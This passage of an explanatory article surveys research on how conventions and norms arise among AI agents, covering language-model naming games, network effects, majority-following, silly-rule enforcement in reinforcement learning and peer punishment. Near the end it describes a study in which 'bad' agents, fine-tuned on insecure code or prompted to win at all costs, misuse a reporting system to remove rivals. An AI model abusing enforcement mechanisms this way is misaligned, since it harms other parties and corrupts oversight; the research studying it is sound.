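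- With "American" and "Mexican", single agents leaned toward "Mexican", and populations settled on it even more often.
- With "White" and "African", single agents were neutral, but populations favored "African".
- With "straight" and "gay", single agents leaned toward "straight", but populations favored "gay".

The minimal naming game can produce only the first pattern. Its agents have fixed biases, so interaction can strengthen a preference but can't create or reverse one. A language model's preference changes with its memory, so its first choice may not predict its later ones well.

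The direction of the bias also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models treated "her" and "his" almost identically, but populations of Phi-4 and QwQ agents favored "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents favored "his". The agents were choosing labels in a game played for points, and the words weren't part of a sentence and didn't refer to a person, so the results don't show how the models would treat women and men in other tasks.

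Population size strengthened these biases. In GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose as follows:

| Agents | Runs ending in "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In populations above a threshold size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word. They call its rival the weak word. The threshold ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Size could also change which word a population favored. Llama populations favored "straight" when they had fewer than six agents and "gay" when they had six or more. A test with only a few agents can therefore mispredict which word a larger population will favor.

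Flint and colleagues found the same growth in bias when agents also exchanged short explanations of their choices, but only in a more limited set of tests.

### Why large populations become predictable

Early luck matters much more in a small group. If every agent's first choice is a coin toss, the share choosing one word typically differs from half by about 16 percentage points among 10 agents, but by only about half a point among 10,000. A small group can therefore settle on the weak word by chance before the models' habits have much effect, while in a large group even a slight pull toward the strong word is enough to outweigh chance.

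Size alone doesn't create this pull. If agents treated both words exactly alike, the winner would remain a toss-up however large the population was.

To predict the outcome without simulating individual agents, Flint and colleagues treat the population as infinitely large and track the share of agents with each possible memory:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The symbols mean the following:

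- xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, one of the 1,365 possibilities.
- dxₖ/dt is how fast that share is changing. One unit of time t is one interaction per agent, on average.
- −xₖ is the loss from state k, because every interaction updates an agent's memory.
- xᵢ xⱼ is the chance that an agent in state i meets one in state j.
- Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that this meeting moves the agent in state i to state k.
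- The two Σ signs add up the gains from all possible pairs of states.

The values of Pₖ(i, j) come from the policy table. Suppose an agent in state i chooses "he" with probability 0.8, and its partner in state j chooses it with probability 0.6. Both choose "he" with probability 0.48, and both choose "she" with probability 0.08. The probability that only the agent chooses "he" is 0.32, and the probability that only the partner does is 0.12. Each of these four outcomes adds a different entry to the agent's memory and so leads to a different state k.

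The shares of agents in each state stop changing when every state gains agents as fast as it loses them. This happens, for example, when every agent's memory contains only the first word, or when every agent's memory contains only the second. Such a consensus is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and word pair, either both consensuses were stable or only the strong word's was. When both are stable, the starting point determines which word the population settles on. A large population that starts with empty memories settles on the strong word, but the same population could keep the weak word if it already used it.

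The equation also explains why large Llama populations never agreed on "less" or "more", nor on "old" or "young". For "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so the agents move away from it and keep using both.

### Language models on networks

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same policy tables for populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared unrestricted contact with three kinds of random network. In the sparsest, every agent had four neighbors. In the other two, some agents had more neighbors than others, and one of these networks had large hubs.

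Agreement was fastest with unrestricted contact and slowest with four neighbors each for GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ. Among 10,000 QwQ agents, the delay depended strongly on the word pair and on how many neighbors each agent had:

| Neighbors per agent | Time to agreement compared with unrestricted contact |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 to 12.2 times as long |
| 16 | At most 1.8 times as long |
| 256 | At most 1.05 times as long |

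Llama was less regular. For three word pairs, it was fastest on the sparsest network.

Even a twelvefold delay is far smaller than the slowdown on a ring. These networks have random links, so most agents are only a few steps apart and large isolated regions can't easily form. The study didn't test rings or grids, where the classical theory predicts the longest delays.

Still, lasting contacts usually slowed agreement. Passaro and colleagues repeated the simulations on the network with hubs, but reshuffled the links before every interaction, so each agent kept the same number of links but had no lasting neighbors. Agreement typically took 14% less time, and 45% less in the ten slowest cases. Lasting neighbors can support a local agreement that conflicts with the rest of the population, as in the regions on a ring.

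Yet lasting neighbors also made agreement possible in one case where it had failed. With unrestricted contact, none of the Llama populations agreed on "old" or "young". With four neighbors per agent, all of them did, typically within 64 to 79 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents. They also all agreed when the number of neighbors varied only slightly between agents, but almost never when the network had large hubs. Agreement disappeared again when the researchers reshuffled the links. Lasting neighbors probably help because repeated meetings let a few of them fill their memories with one word, which makes them less likely to switch. The same networks didn't help with "less" and "more", except in 10% of runs in the smallest populations.

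Changing the network rarely affected which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs under all conditions. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" beat "he" in every run with 10,000 agents and unrestricted contact, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four neighbors.

Whether hubs learn faster than agents with few neighbors depends on whether one counts rounds or interactions. When links are activated at random, an agent with k neighbors takes part, on average, in 2k/⟨k⟩ interactions per round, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of neighbors. In the network with large hubs, ⟨k⟩ was 8.64, so an agent with 4 neighbors has about 0.9 interactions per round and one with 50 has about 12. Passaro and colleagues found that hubs reached a given success rate in slightly fewer rounds than agents with few neighbors,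 but hubs had typically taken part in more than eight times as many interactions by then. Hubs were ahead because they had more practice, even though they learned less from each interaction.

### A thousand agents agreeing unprompted

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reports on an experiment in which agents agreed without any reward for doing so. The experiment comes from De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The details here come from a preprint they first posted in 2024, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*.

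This game differs from the one Ashery and colleagues used. The agents have no memory and don't meet in pairs. Half start with one arbitrary option and half with the other. At each step, one agent gets a list of every other agent's current choice and picks an option to support. The prompt includes no instruction to agree with anyone.

De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly each model follows the majority. Let m be the difference between the numbers of agents supporting the two options, divided by N. An agent chooses the first option with a probability close to

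P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is what the researchers call the majority force. Suppose 60% of agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 chooses it about 60% of the time and so roughly reproduces the proportions it sees. With a β of 3, it does so about 77% of the time. Like the assertive models described earlier, it exaggerates the majority, and a small lead can grow.

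Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, β, in a larger group. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the opposite option with a probability of about e^(−2β). The expected number of dissenters among N agents is therefore about N × e^(−2β), which is below one only if β is greater than ½ × ln N. The required β is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β falls as the group grows, while the β needed for agreement rises. The size at which the two meet is the largest group that can be expected to agree in a reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents failed to agree, so the researchers split them by opinion and kept splitting until the groups were small enough to agree.

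The evidence at 1,000 agents is limited. In the preprint, the time GPT-4 Turbo needed to converge at that size comes from a single run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, so the researchers could give only a lower limit on the size of its largest group. More capable models generally had higher size limits, but the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so this doesn't establish how today's models would behave.

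These size limits are compatible with Flint and colleagues' finding that larger populations become more predictable. In De Marzo's game, every additional agent lengthens the list in the prompt, and the models follow the majority less closely when the list is long. In the naming game, an agent sees only its last five encounters whatever the population size, so adding agents doesn't make its choice harder.

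## Do arbitrary rules help agents learn to enforce useful ones?

In the naming game, agents gain by all using the same word, whichever word it is. Groups also enforce arbitrary rules that don't help anyone coordinate. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of the Awá people of Brazil, whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine hunting trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They use only dark feathers, and they keep their arrows warm in smoke, although a cold arrow also works. The others mock one man who makes longer arrows with brightly colored feathers, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

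Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule like this a silly rule, meaning that nobody else gains anything material when a person follows it. An important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits others. A silly rule can still mean a great deal to the people who follow it. The Awá, for example, associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors.

Simulations suggest that enforcing silly rules, which have no apparent benefit of their own, could help a group enforce its important rules, because members find out sooner whether others will punish violations and get more practice at punishing. Both benefits occur only if the silly rules take little effort, and the benefit from practice was temporary.

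### Finding out whether a group enforces its rules

In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, members of a group know all its rules but don't know how many of the other members enforce them. Punishers react to every violation, and everyone else ignores them all. An interaction goes as follows:

1. Chance pairs two members and selects a rule.
2. Any punisher in the pair pays a small cost to signal that it will punish.
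3. Chance makes one member the potential victim and the other the bystander.
4. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
5. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when the outsider doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way.

Before each interaction, a member can leave the group for good and get a payoff of 0 from then on. If signaling is free, staying is worthwhile when more than half of the members are punishers.

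Every interaction reveals whether one more partner is a punisher, and an interaction under a silly rule does so without putting the victim at risk. Interactions under silly rules also add to the important ones rather than replacing them, so if 90% of interactions involve silly rules, a member has ten interactions for each important one.

Members update their beliefs by counting. A member's belief consists of two numbers, one for punishers and one for non-punishers, and its estimate of the share of punishers is the first number divided by the total. Suppose a member starts with 1.2 and 0.8, so its estimate is 60%, which happens to be correct. It then has one important interaction, either alone or along with nine silly ones:

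| | No silly rules | 90% silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| Partners observed | 1 | 10 |
| Example of what it sees | 1 non-punisher | 6 punishers, 4 non-punishers |
| New numbers | 1.2 and 1.8 | 7.2 and 4.8 |
| New estimate | 40% | 60% |

If the member leaves whenever its estimate is below half, it has a 40% chance of leaving by mistake after one observation. After ten observations, it leaves only if it has met four or fewer punishers, which happens 17% of the time. Members in the model also consider what they could learn by staying longer, but more observations improve their decisions too.

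Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for the case where signaling is free. As the share of silly rules, d, approaches 100%, members do as well as if they knew the exact share of punishers. To see why, suppose a member observes 1/√(1 − d) interactions before deciding whether to stay. The average number of important interactions among these is only √(1 − d). If d is 99.99%, the member observes 100 interactions but expects only 0.01 of them to be important, so it can learn a lot about the share of punishers at almost no risk.

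The proof requires that adding silly rules doesn't make important rewards arrive later in effect. Members value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, by a factor γ for each interaction. With silly rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace this factor with

γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and d is 90%, the new discount factor is 0.99, so ten interactions reduce a reward's value by about as much as one did before.

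### When silly rules cost too much

Signaling is not free in practice, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations with various costs, using 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. They compared three situations:

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Members' initial estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, with confidence | Groups shrink and collapse more often |
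| Shaken confidence | 60% | 60%, with little confidence | More groups survive, if signaling is cheap |
| Loss of punishers | 40% | 60%, with little confidence | Groups collapse sooner, if signaling is cheap |

In the stable group, members already know what they need to know, so silly rules only reduce their payoffs. Suppose each signal lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02 and 95% of interactions are silly. A punisher then signals 20 times for each important interaction, losing 0.4 in total. An important interaction is worth only 0.2 on average, even to the victim, who has a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 1.

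When members had lost confidence for no good reason, silly rules that imposed little burden helped groups stay together. About 75% of groups with 90% silly rules survived until each member had been through about 250 important interactions, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules were less likely to survive, and those that survived first lost most of their members.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also count the faster collapse in the third situation as a benefit, which they call adaptability. Members of such a group lose more than they gain, so they are better off leaving early. But in the model they cannot recruit punishers or persuade others to enforce the rules, so they can adapt only by leaving.

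The argument depends on punishers enforcing every rule, because silly rules are informative only to the extent that the same people enforce both silly and useful ones. If a real group enforced a dress code strictly but ignored fraud, a newcomer who judged the group by its dress code would be misled.

### A world with a slow poison

The members of that group never have to learn how to punish, but the neural networks in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) do. Köster, who also led the Allelopathic Harvest study, wrote the paper with Hadfield-Menell and others.

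Eight agents, chosen at random from a population of 12, took part in each episode of 1,000 steps. They moved around a small grid eating berries of 24 colors. Berries were plentiful, so the agents had little reason to compete. Each berry was worth 4 points, but pink berries were poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry.

Agents could also fire a beam at one another. In some populations, certain berries were taboo. An agent that ate a taboo berry changed color in the eyes of the other agents, though it couldn't see its own mark. The mark disappeared once another agent hit it with the beam. The payoffs from a hit depended on whether the target had a mark:

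| Target | Agent that fires | Target's payoff | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The agents started with random behavior and no concept of rules or punishment. Firing at everyone is a bad strategy because it yields a net gain only if more than 57% of targets (20/35) are marked. Hitting a marked agent gives nearly as much reward as eating four berries, so chasing one is worthwhile if it takes less time than finding four berries.

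Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, only the poisonous berry was. In the third, a harmless berry was also taboo, which added a silly rule to the important one.

By the strict definition from 2018, even the taboo on poison would be silly, because an agent that obeys it protects only itself. Köster and colleagues count it as important because it directly affects welfare. Using this taboo also limits what the experiment can show about cooperation, because the agents eat poison without knowing that it harms them, whereas people who litter or goof off usually do so knowingly and gain from it.

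### The order in which agents learned

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. By the time it took effect, an agent had eaten many other berries, and nothing indicated which one had poisoned it. The training method probably made the connection harder to learn, because each network received its experience in stretches of 100 steps, and a poisonous berry and its effect would hardly ever appear in the same stretch.

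A taboo replaces this delayed harm with a penalty that can come within a few steps. In both conditions with taboos, agents learned three things in turn:

1. They stopped hitting unmarked agents, which immediately raised the group's total reward.
2. They got better at hitting marked agents, so the number of justified punishments rose.
3. They began to avoid taboo berries, so there were fewer violations left to punish.

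The order matters because an agent has little reason to avoid taboo berries until others punish reliably. An agent that skips a taboo berry gives up at most 4 points, since there are plenty of other berries, but it loses 35 points if it is punished. Avoiding the berry is therefore clearly worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11% (4/35).

Agents with two taboos at first ate more forbidden berries and punished one another more than agents with one. If an untrained agent picks colors at random, it breaks a rule with one berry in 12 instead of one in 24, so others get about twice as many chances to practice punishing violations. Later in training, the agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many types were forbidden, and spent less time poisoned.

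The silly rule increased the group's total reward only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The results for the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for testing ten periods. Both conditions with taboos ended up better than the one without, so the important rule had a net benefit.

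### Does early punishment lead to later avoidance?

If practice is the reason, agents in populations that punish more at first should spend less time poisoned later. Köster and colleagues checked this across 15 populations in each of the two conditions with taboos, comparing the amount of punishment in the first fifth of training with the time agents spent poisoned in the second fifth.

With only the important rule, the correlation was strong (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). With the silly rule added, it was weaker and not statistically significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). An April 2021 draft gave the second correlation as −0.50, also not quite significant. The draft suggests that the correlation may be weaker because populations with the silly rule all punished a lot early on, leaving less variation to compare.

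A correlation across populations can be misleading because every agent reacts to all the others. Köster and colleagues therefore saved copies of the agents at 20 points in training and tested them one at a time. They put each agent in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked player and measured how quickly it ate the berry or fired at the player, with a limit of 30 steps. The agents didn't learn during these tests.

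Agents trained with both the silly rule and the important rule avoided the poisonous berry more than agents trained with only the important rule, and they were quicker to punish a marked player. They also avoided the harmless taboo berry. Early readiness to punish was again associated with later avoidance of poison, strongly among agents trained with only the important rule (r = −0.86) and less clearly among those trained with both (r = −0.46, p = 0.085).

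These tests rule out the possibility that agents avoided poison only because of how others were behaving at the time, but they don't isolate practice as the cause of the improvement. The best evidence that practice was the cause is the comparison between conditions, because the researchers chose which populations got the silly rule.

### Does skill at punishing transfer between rules?

Köster and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a silly rule gives agents practice at punishing, which also helps them enforce the important rule. Whichever rule a player broke, an agent has to notice that the player is marked, approach it and aim. Practice at complying doesn't carry over, because an agent has to learn to recognize each forbidden color separately. Once agents punish quickly and reliably, all of them can learn more easily which berries to avoid.

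This explanation fits the data, but the design of the game makes the transfer almost automatic. A marked agent looks the same whether it ate the poisonous berry or the harmless one, so a punisher only has to learn to fire at marked agents, whichever rule they broke. A harder test would use a different mark for each rule, or no mark at all, so that agents had to recognize the violations themselves. Another useful test would compare the silly rule with other sources of practice, such as more poisonous berries.

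There is some evidence that people carry over their way of punishing from one violation to another. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to violations such as swearing at a daycare. The options were to do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid the person or make a derogatory remark. Participants then saw how other people had responded to different violations, with one type of punishment appearing in 15 of 22 cases, before judging the original violations again.

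People who had mostly seen gossip became more likely to choose it, even though they had seen it used against different violations. The estimated probability of choosing gossip rose from 2.6% to 6.0% in this group and by about one percentage point in the others. The effects for avoidance and remarks were smaller. Participants only imagined their reactions, and 293 of them were women, so the study is limited evidence of how people in general behave. It also covers people's choice of punishment but not their skill in carrying it out. Still, it suggests that people learn something general about enforcement from seeing particular rules enforced.

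### Who pays the punishers?

In the berry world, the taboo on certain berries is built in, and so is a reward of 15 points for punishing a marked agent. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful but ordinary people had to do the punishing. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how the rules or the reward could arise. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, by contrast, agents work out what the group disapproves of from one another's sanctions.

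Without the reward, an agent that punished anyone would lose 20 points, so extra violations would give it no reason to practice punishing. The result therefore applies to groups whose members already gain something from punishing, such as status, satisfaction or protection from criticism for doing nothing. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that getting people to punish violations also gets people to comply, because people avoid what others punish. But they say it is still an open question why people take on the burden of punishing.

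For the same reason, the experiment can't establish why human societies have silly rules. Such rules may help people recognize members of their own group. People may also copy them along with useful customs because they can't tell the two apart. For example, adding ash to maize during cooking helps prevent a serious vitamin deficiency, but many people who do it can't explain why. Köster and colleagues note that a benefit to the group doesn't by itself explain how a rule arose.

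### Why the benefit fades

A silly rule continues to hurt the group after its members have learned to punish. The group loses 20 points for each justified punishment, and punishing violations of a silly rule prevents no direct harm. Agents also have to pass up a harmless berry. This second loss is small in the berry world because 22 other types are both safe and permitted. A taboo on a major source of food would cause a much larger loss.

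In the earlier drafts, the researchers suggest that these drawbacks may explain why agents with the silly rule no longer earned more total reward, even though they were still poisoned less. They also mention that the agents may have avoided poison partly by moving more slowly, which would mean eating fewer good berries. In the 2021 draft, they say these drawbacks strongly counteract the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

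If practice is the only benefit, it would make sense to drop the silly rule once everyone can punish well, but nobody has tested what happens when it is dropped. In the same team's 2020 preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, some populations with only the important rule went back to punishing unmarked agents after learning not to, while populations with the silly rule didn't. The silly rule may therefore have helped agents retain their skill as well as acquire it, which is a reason for caution about dropping it. But such relapses are common in deep reinforcement learning, and the preprint doesn't establish what caused these.

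### More players and slower poison

The 2020 preprint also tested whether the advantage of a silly rule depended on the environment. The researchers expected the advantage to grow with more players, because each would see more violations and have less distance to cover when chasing offenders. They also expected it to grow when the poison was harder to identify, because agents would have more to gain from good enforcement.

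| What varied | Values tested | Did the advantage of the silly rule vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Players per episode | 6 to 10 | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Types of berry | 16 to 28 | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Steps before the poison acts | 50 to 150 | Yes (p = 0.004) |

The advantage tended to be larger with more players, more types of berry and longer delays, but it didn't rise steadily with any of them. For example, it peaked at eight players and was lower at nine and ten. The statistical tests show only that the advantage differed between settings, not that it changed in the expected direction.

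Eight players was also the standard setting, and the researchers had used its results to choose which part of training to compare. If the advantage came earlier or later with nine or ten players, their comparison would have missed some of it. Each combination of setting and rules also had only about seven populations on average. The evidence that silly rules help more in larger or more difficult worlds is therefore weak, and the version published in 2022 doesn't include these tests.

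### Arbitrary rules and language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the berry experiment or tried a version of it with language models. The closest recent work, *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), uses silly rules for a different purpose. It tests whether a language-model newcomer can discover a rule that a community enforces. The rules are arbitrary, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", so that the models can't already know them from training.

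The community was two agents running GPT-5 nano that discussed difficult exam questions. They shared their reasoning with a newcomer only if the newcomer followed the hidden rule, and otherwise replied "No response." The newcomer, which ran the small model Gemma 3 4B, answered more questions correctly when it saw their reasoning, so it had good reason to learn the rule.

A record of the last ten discussions wasn't enough for newcomers to learn the rules, even when the newcomer was a stronger Claude Sonnet model. Newcomers did much better when a separate component examined the community's messages and edited their answers to match. But success still varied widely with the type of rule and the model the component used.

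Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best also copied the most habits. In a final test, some habits used up many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering, and newcomers had a 200-word limit. Most newcomers became worse at both following the rule and answering the questions, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model for the editing component, both scores fell by more than half. Preschool children are more selective, since they copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback.

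The practice argument is harder to apply to language models. The berry agents could learn from violations of arbitrary rules because a visible mark identified every offender. An extra arbitrary rule might confuse a newcomer that can't tell an enforced rule from a personal habit, rather than give it useful practice. Wynn and colleagues didn't test this, because their newcomers only had to follow rules and never enforced any.

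## When does punishment by peers sustain a norm, and which norm?

Agents in the berry world earned a built-in reward for punishing others. Elsewhere, punishing someone usually takes time or effort and may provoke retaliation, while most of the benefit goes to others. Each member of a group therefore has a reason to leave the punishing to someone else.

### The second-order free-rider problem

Suppose ten agents share a project. In each round, an agent can work, which costs it 4 points and gives 1 point to every agent, including itself. If all ten work, each gets 6 points. An agent that idles while the other nine work gets 9, so without enforcement they all idle and get nothing.

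Now let agents punish idlers, paying 0.5 points each time to take 1 point from an idler. Idling gains an agent 3 points, so it no longer pays once at least four others punish. Suppose also that every agent forgets to work in one round out of ten, so there is always some punishing to do. The average payoffs per round are as follows:

| Situation | Agent | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All ten punish | Each agent | 4.05 |
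| Nine punish | Each of the nine | 4.15 |
| Nine punish | The one that doesn't | 4.50 |
| Nobody punishes, so nobody works | Each agent | 0 |

Every agent is much better off with enforcement than without it, but each would do better still by working and letting the others punish. This is the second-order free-rider problem, as distinct from the first-order problem of idling.

In this example, agents can stop punishing one at a time until five punishers are left. If another stops, each of the remaining four faces only three punishers, and idling no longer leaves them worse off overall. With five left, a farsighted agent would therefore keep punishing, but an agent that copies whoever earns most would still stop, because non-punishers always earn more than punishers. Henrich and Boyd (2001) make the related point that even where punishing benefits the punisher overall, punishers can become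 only modestly common.

Enforcement can also erode when nobody breaks the norm. Punishers then have no one to punish, so they get the same payoff as everyone else. *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* points out that nothing then restores the share of punishers if it drifts down. Once the share is low enough, violations start again and punishing substantially reduces a punisher's payoff.

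Punishers can waste less effort by first finding out how many others are willing to punish. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which punishers signal their willingness and act only if enough others signal too. Under this rule, two or three punishers in the ten-agent group would keep their points, since they are too few to deter anyone.

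### Punishing those who fail to punish

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod suggested that a group might also punish members who ignore violations, and he called the willingness to do this a metanorm. In the example above, an agent saves 0.45 points per round by not punishing. If the group took 1 point from the agent each time it ignored an idler, the agent would lose 0.9 points per round, twice what it saves.

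Axelrod tested the idea in a simulation with 20 players, each scored from 0 to 7 for boldness and for vengefulness. *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that this gives 64 possible strategies. Bold players break the rule even when others are likely to see them, and vengeful players are likely to punish violations they see. Successful strategies leave more offspring. The players only partly established a norm without metanorms, but with them the population moved toward high vengefulness and low boldness.

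The result depends partly on the convenient assumption that the same vengefulness score governs both kinds of punishment, so no player can punish rule-breakers while ignoring those who fail to punish. If players could separate the two, they could leave the punishment of non-punishers to others, and adding a further level of punishment would only move the problem up a level. Henrich and Boyd's solution is a mild tendency to copy the majority. Occasions for punishment become rarer at each higher level, so an agent gains less by not punishing, and conformity can eventually outweigh that gain.

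Axelrod's results are also fragile. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt his simulation and got the opposite results by running it for longer or slightly changing some parameters.

Among people, metanorms don't always favor punishment. Désilets and colleagues cite a survey of 57 countries in which people in Canada and the United States generally thought it more appropriate to do nothing than to punish, while people in 26 countries favored verbal confrontation. Their own participants in Quebec chose to do nothing 73% of the time before they saw how others reacted.

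### Punishment can stabilize almost anything

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that punishment can stabilize almost any behavior, useful or not, if the group also punishes those who don't punish.

We can see why by replacing work in the example with a ritual that takes 4 points from each agent that performs it and helps nobody. An agent that skips the ritual saves 4 points but loses 9 when the other members punish it. An agent that stops punishing gets punished too. Nobody can gain by changing alone, although each agent now averages −4.95 points per round and would get 0 if they all stopped. The silly rules discussed earlier are a version of this ritual that takes few points from those who follow it.

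Effective enforcement is therefore not evidence that a norm benefits the group. Which norm a group enforces depends on how its members came to punish one behavior rather than another.

### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learn a norm's content by watching who gets punished. Agents can punish one another by firing a beam. Whenever one agent has another within range, the whole population learns what the first agent saw and whether it fired. The researchers compare this to a shared database of which drivers honked at which others.

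Each agent has two additions to an ordinary reinforcement learner:

- A classifier, which is a neural network that looks at one image and estimates the probability *p* that an agent in that situation would fire. Its training error is −log *p* if the agent fired and −log(1 − *p*) if it didn't. An estimate of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11 after a shot but 2.3 if the agent held its fire.
- An incentive to agree with the group. An agent that fires gets a small bonus if its own classifier puts the probability at 50% or more, and otherwise loses twice that amount. In the berry game, the bonus is 0.2 and the loss 0.4, compared with 1 or 2 points for eating a berry.

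The game doesn't define any behavior as wrong. The agents fire haphazardly at first, but if they happen to hit one kind of target more often, their classifiers pick up the pattern. The bonus then leads them to repeat the pattern, which makes it easier to learn. The bonus also removes the second-order free-rider problem by design, since agents earn it only by punishing.

One test used a version of Allelopathic Harvest in which eight agents prefer red berries, eight prefer green and nobody prefers blue. Agents still take on the color they plant, but they may turn gray after eating, so gray agents are usually free riders. The first hit freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterward deducts 10 points from the target and removes it for 25 steps.

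In the other game, agents eat apples, which grow faster when the agents have cleaned up mostly one of two kinds of pollution. This creates the same start-up and free-rider problems as the berry game.

Across 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game, populations with classifiers earned more reward on average than populations of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit. In the berry game, the leading color's average share rose above 50%. Agents hit each other about as often as before in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from how they used the beam. In the berry game, the classifiers widened the gap in the risk of being hit between agents that planted the leading color and those that free rode or planted the second most common color. In the earlier version of this game, by contrast, being able to remove rivals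 had made agreement harder.

The agents didn't always learn a norm that suited them. Some populations settled on blue, which gave every agent 1 point per berry, whereas red or green would have given half of them 2.

Vinitsky and colleagues also changed parts of the design in the cleaning game:

| Change | Effect on the group's reward |
|---|---|
| Classifiers keep learning throughout training | Rises early, then falls sharply |
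| Agents learn only from sanctions they witness | Still better than ordinary learners, but worse than with public sanctions |
| Bonus and loss are equal | Slightly lower |

The first result may have the same cause as the erosion described earlier. Once agents stop doing something, the classifiers get no new examples of it being punished and may stop classifying it as something the group disapproves of. The main experiments avoided this by freezing the classifiers partway through training.

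Every agent in these populations had the classifier and the incentive, so the comparison is between a population of only enforcers and one with none. It can't show how many enforcers a norm needs.

### Sanctions that fill unpopular roles

Some norms require different things of different members. A group may need guards as well as farmers, for example, even though members gain more from farming. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) models groups whose members learn by trial and error which role benefits them most. After each round, members reward or punish one another by amounts that depend only on their two roles, and the table of these amounts is the group's norm.

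In an invented example with ten agents, farmers earn 5 points each if there are at least two guards, 4 if there is one and 2 if there are none. Guards always earn 1. Without sanctions, all ten agents farm and get 2 points each. If each farmer has to pay each guard 0.4 points, everyone gets 4.2 when there are eight farmers and two guards. A guard that switched to farming would get 3.6, and a farmer that became a third guard would get 3.8, so both roles remain filled.

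Yaman and colleagues searched for such rules instead of writing them by hand. They started with random sanctions, repeatedly made small changes and kept those that raised the group's average payoff after subtracting a penalty for each rule. The norms that emerged redistributed income toward useful roles that paid too little. Groups with these norms earned more than groups of purely self-interested or purely altruistic agents.

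However, agents in this model have to sanction, although those without recent earnings can't give rewards. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming a metanorm that requires everyone to take part. The procedure also selects norms for the group's payoff, which is why they turn out useful. The model shows that sanctions can support a division of labor, but not that self-interested agents would choose to impose them.

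### When punishing removes a competitor

With language-model agents, the problem can instead be that punishing others is too attractive. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies agents in three competitive settings: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbot services and fishing in a shared lake. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and at first any report removed its target from the competition.

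Half the agents in every population were good and half were bad. In some populations, the bad agents ran a version of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. In others, the researchers prompted the bad agents to win at all costs or to misuse the reports.

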